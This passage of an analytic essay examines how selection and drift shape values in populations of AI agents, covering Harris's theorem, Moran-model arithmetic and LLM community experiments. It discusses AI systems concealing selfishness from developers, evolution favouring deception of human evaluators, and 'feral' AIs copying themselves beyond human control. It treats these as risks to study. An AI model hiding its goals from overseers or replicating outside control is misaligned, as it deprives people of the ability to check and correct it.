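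An AI system might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. That is a good reply to the claim that selection would create selfishness, but selection can also act on traits that already exist. If a training accident made a few systems selfish and they concealed it, developers would remove the openly selfish systems and leave the hidden ones. Whether the hidden type then spread would depend on any advantage it had in being copied.

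Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", meaning they copy themselves without human control and compete for computing power and money. But they expect that superintelligent systems would still plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. Planning changes how new variants arise, but it doesn't by itself stop selection between planners. Agents whose plans worked better would still grow faster.

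### Digital workers and their owners

Hanson expects selection on digital minds to be much stronger than selection on people is now. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he considers AIs as capable as humans and emulations, which are software versions of human brains. Their makers could copy such minds faster than the economy grows, so unless regulation prevented it, wages would fall to the bare cost of keeping a mind running. Poverty and war could then eliminate digital minds as easily as they eliminated our ancestors a few centuries ago. (A commenter asked whether such dangers, disease above all, wouldn't be easy to prevent in a virtual world.)

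Hanson is less sure about the other conditions for selection. Cheaper travel and communication would push digital minds towards a single world culture, although the transition from humans to digital minds might lead different groups to diverge. He sees no reason for their cultures' norms to change at a very different rate from ours, allowing for the faster pace of their lives. He also warns that people may control digital minds too tightly for them to form cultures of their own. As before, "drift" means change in a culture's norms that selection doesn't check, whether or not that change is random.

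At subsistence wages, small differences in values can determine which digital workers survive. A worker that earns 1% more than its running costs can't survive for long if it spends 2% of its wages on anything else. A dominant agent, by contrast, has far more than it needs to survive. Selection could therefore be very strong among billions of digital workers and very weak among the few agents that own the computers they run on.

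### Harris's proof, and what it leaves out

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives conditions under which selection among AI programs pushes fitness to the highest level they can reach. In his model, each program designs successors, and people decide how much computing power those successors receive. This amount is the program's fitness, f. If yₘ is the quantity of program m in one generation, and Qₙₘ is the probability that m designs program n, the quantity of n in the next generation is

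yₙ′ = Σ Qₙₘ × fₘ × yₘ,

where the sum runs over all programs m. Programs never return to an earlier design, so their history forms a branching tree.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every program designs only one kind of successor, and each is slightly worse than the last, fitness falls forever because there are no alternatives to select from. Harris therefore adds two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, f*, among the programs that can eventually arise. And every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and makes only exact copies of itself.

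The proof compares two groups of programs:

1. Choose a fitness level a that is below f* but above (1 − η) × f*. Put all locked programs with fitness above a in one group and every other program in the rest.
2. At least one program with fitness above a will eventually arise. Its locked copies multiply by more than a in every generation, and they never leave the first group.
3. The rest can multiply by at most a. Some of its programs have fitness of a or less. Any others must be unlocked, and each sends at least a share η of its successors to the locked group, so it adds at most (1 − η) × f* to the rest, which is less than a.
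4. The locked group therefore grows faster, and its share approaches 100%. Since a can be as close to f* as one likes, average fitness approaches f*.

A lineage with even slightly higher fitness wins under these rules. If two locked lineages with fitnesses of 1 and 0.99 start in equal quantities, the fitter one will be about 23,000 times as abundant as the other after 1,000 generations.

The model behind Harris's theorem contains no genetic drift. Chance affects only which successor a program designs, and the model treats even that as an exact proportion. If programs have a 1% probability of producing a locked copy, exactly 1% of all successors are locked copies. With five programs that each make one successor, 95% of generations would contain no locked copy. If one did appear with a 1% advantage over its rivals, it would take over only about a fifth of the time in the Moran model. The theorem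 therefore describes very large populations and gives little guidance about five agents.

Some value differences are also neutral under the theorem, because programs with equal fitness can have different values and convergence to f* doesn't determine which of them survive. Harris treats a program's usefulness to people as only partly predictable from its fitness. If average usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and stays within limits, the population's expected usefulness approaches the average for programs with the highest fitness. The outcome could still be disastrous if a single bad program could do unlimited harm.

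Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two independent parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. Under the same conditions, evolution maximises both, however small the reward for deception. A reward of 1% would hardly matter among five competing systems, but choosing among thousands of candidates comes much closer to Harris's assumptions. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. AI systems might still learn to game the tests, but they would no longer gain from deceiving people.

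Harris acknowledges that his programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to their rivals' behaviour. These omissions matter most with few agents, because each agent has a large effect on the others.

### Neutral values can still disappear

Where chance determines which values persist, most of the original values are lost. In the Moran model, a population of five equally fit agents all descend from one of the original agents after 16 replacements on average, and a population of 1,000 after about a million. If one generation is N replacements, where N is the number of agents, this takes about three generations for five agents and about 1,000 generations for 1,000 agents.

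After that, new differences arise only from imperfect copying. Suppose a value gives agents a 1% advantage in filling vacancies, but copying errors destroy it ten times as often as they restore it. This is the two-state model used earlier for the drift barrier, with agents in place of genes. In the Moran model, if errors are rare, N agents spend r^(N − 1)/10 times as long with the value as without it, where r is 1.01. With five agents, r^(N − 1) is only 1.04, so they spend about 9.6 times as long without the value as with it, close to the ten to one that errors alone would produce. With 1,000 agents, r^(N − 1) is about 20,700, so they spend about 2,000 times as long with the value as without it.

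The table gives the share of time that the agents have the helpful value.

| Advantage of the value | 5 agents | 50 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 9.4% | 14% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 13% | 91% | almost 100% |
| 100% | 62% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A 1% advantage needs about 232 agents to balance this bias. With only five agents, the advantage would have to be about 78%.

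Such changes may be slow. If 1% of copies lose the value, a group of five agents that all have it will lose it after about 500 replacements on average, or 5,000 years at one replacement every ten years. Agents that frequently redesign themselves could change much sooner, since they don't have to wait for a rival to fail.

Freezing the agents' shares doesn't prevent this. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance per year of losing a value and a 0.01% chance of regaining it. An agent that starts with the value then has a 39% chance of holding it after 1,000 years, and about a 9% chance in the long run.

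Nobody has measured the direction or size of such a bias for the values of states or AI systems, so ten to one is only an illustration. In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested one reason to expect some bias. He argued that slack, meaning freedom from intense competition, leads to random change, and that most such changes lead away from both fitness and what people value. Some people hope instead that slack would let agents keep values that don't help them compete.

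Values can also differ in how well they survive small copying errors. Harris describes a biological result called "survival of the flattest", which experiments with viruses support. If fitness is pictured as a hill with the best version of a trait at the top, small errors greatly reduce fitness on a narrow hill but hardly matter on a broad one. In Harris's formula for a single trait, a hill about as wide as the typical error loses 38% of its peak growth to badly copied offspring, while one ten times as wide loses 5%. The broad hill therefore wins even if its peak is only two thirds as high. Similarly, a crude value that still works after slight distortion could displace a better but more fragile one, at least in a large population.

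### When values affect alliances

Millidge expects competition to preserve some values, because cooperation is a strong way to compete. A group whose members trust each other can defeat individuals who fight alone, and he thinks human kindness and fairness arose largely for this reason. He lists conditions for the same to happen among AIs, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings and gains from trade. If one agent becomes stronger than all the others combined, it has less reason to cooperate.

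Values of this kind might matter even among five agents. Suppose one agent breaks agreements and the other four punish it, making it three times as likely to fail as any of them. Its chance of taking over then falls from 20% to 0.8%, so the effect of the value would be far above the drift threshold.

Millidge also expects rivals to adapt to whichever agent is winning and to form coalitions against it, which would help several kinds of agent survive. But several commenters on his talk doubted that this would protect human values. One pointed out that AI systems could evolve trust and affection for one another without extending either to people. Another argued that AIs able to copy themselves and merge would gain less from friendship and democracy than people do. Even if selection favours cooperation, much of what people care about in cooperation may be selectively neutral or selected against.

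### A single authority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2004 that unchecked evolution might eventually favour agents without the things that make human life worth living. He thought preventing this in the long run would require what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, such as a world government or a dominant AI.

With only one dominant agent, a singleton, there would be no selection among dominant agents. Its values could still change from one successor to the next, and a successor with altered values would immediately make up the whole population. If each succession has a 1% chance of altering a particular value, that value has about a 50% chance of surviving 69 successions.

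Unlike competing agents, a singleton can devote a lot of resources to checking its successors without a rival overtaking it. Whether it would do so depends on the values it starts with, and it would also have to control selection among its own parts.

### Experiments with language models

Experimenters have begun to study values in groups of AI systems, but the two experiments described here don't separate drift from selection on values. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 agents, all running on the language model GPT-4o. Each day, an agent could work at one of three factories, which together could produce at most 25 units of resources. An agent needed about one unit a day to survive. Agents could also message, attack or give resources to one another, and the population could grow or shrink.

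Zhang and colleagues used prompts to strengthen or suppress one value at a time, from a standard psychological list of ten. When they suppressed benevolence or security in every agent, the population quickly collapsed. Strengthening the desire for power or stimulation kept the population low, while suppressing tradition produced a brief boom. When they varied the share of agents with an altered value, the outcome changed abruptly at about 25% for suppressed benevolence and about 75% for a strengthened desire for power.

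Suppressing benevolence also made communities more fragile. Zhang and colleagues estimated the stable population size and the lower size below which a community tends to collapse, and suppression shrank the gap between them from 19 agents to 5.4. Benevolence had the same kind of effect in communities that started with 100 agents, tested with three runs per condition. Experiments with a second language model showed similar overall trends.

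These values clearly aren't neutral for the community as a whole. But the main measure was the community's total population, not whether benevolent agents outcompeted others in a mixed community. A value can help a group while putting the members who hold it at a disadvantage within the group. The simulation was also a deliberate stress test with scarce resources, which makes cooperation unusually important, and prompts instil values less strongly than training does.

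In a five-week project in 2026, a researcher trained two small language models, with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code, then tracked these values through repeated training. In each round, a model wrote six answers to every question, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the value again on new questions.

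The shift in each round depended mainly on how much the six answers differed in the value and how strongly the judge's preferences correlated with it. The product of these two quantities estimates the effect of selection, much like the covariance term in the Price equation. On a scale from 0 to 1, forecasts based only on the first round missed the final value by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for forecasts that assumed no change.

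Chance still mattered in that project. Some runs that differed only in their random seed moved in opposite directions, because training changed the answers and so changed how the judge's preferences related to the value. A version of the forecast with added noise reproduced the spread of final results fairly well. Within a round, though, random choice can have little effect when there are many questions. If a judge picked two of six answers at random, their average would typically differ from the average of all six by 0.63 standard deviations for one question, but by only 0.06 across 100 questions. A single model can therefore respond to selection much as a large population does. The project varied the judge and the source of the answers but not the size of the pool, so it didn't test how pool size affects the balance between selection and chance.

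A direct test would let agents with different values copy themselves and pass those values on, in populations of several sizes. It would also need a control trait that can't affect success, such as a favourite colour. Under drift alone, a value's share of the population, averaged over many runs, would not change, but selection would move it in a consistent direction.

Such a test would be hard to run with very few agents. In a population of five, a 1% advantage raises one agent's chance of taking over from 20% to 20.4%, and detecting that difference reliably would take about 80,000 runs. With 1,000 agents, 1,000 runs would probably be enough, because a value with that advantage that started in a single agent would take over in about ten runs, compared with about one if it were neutral.
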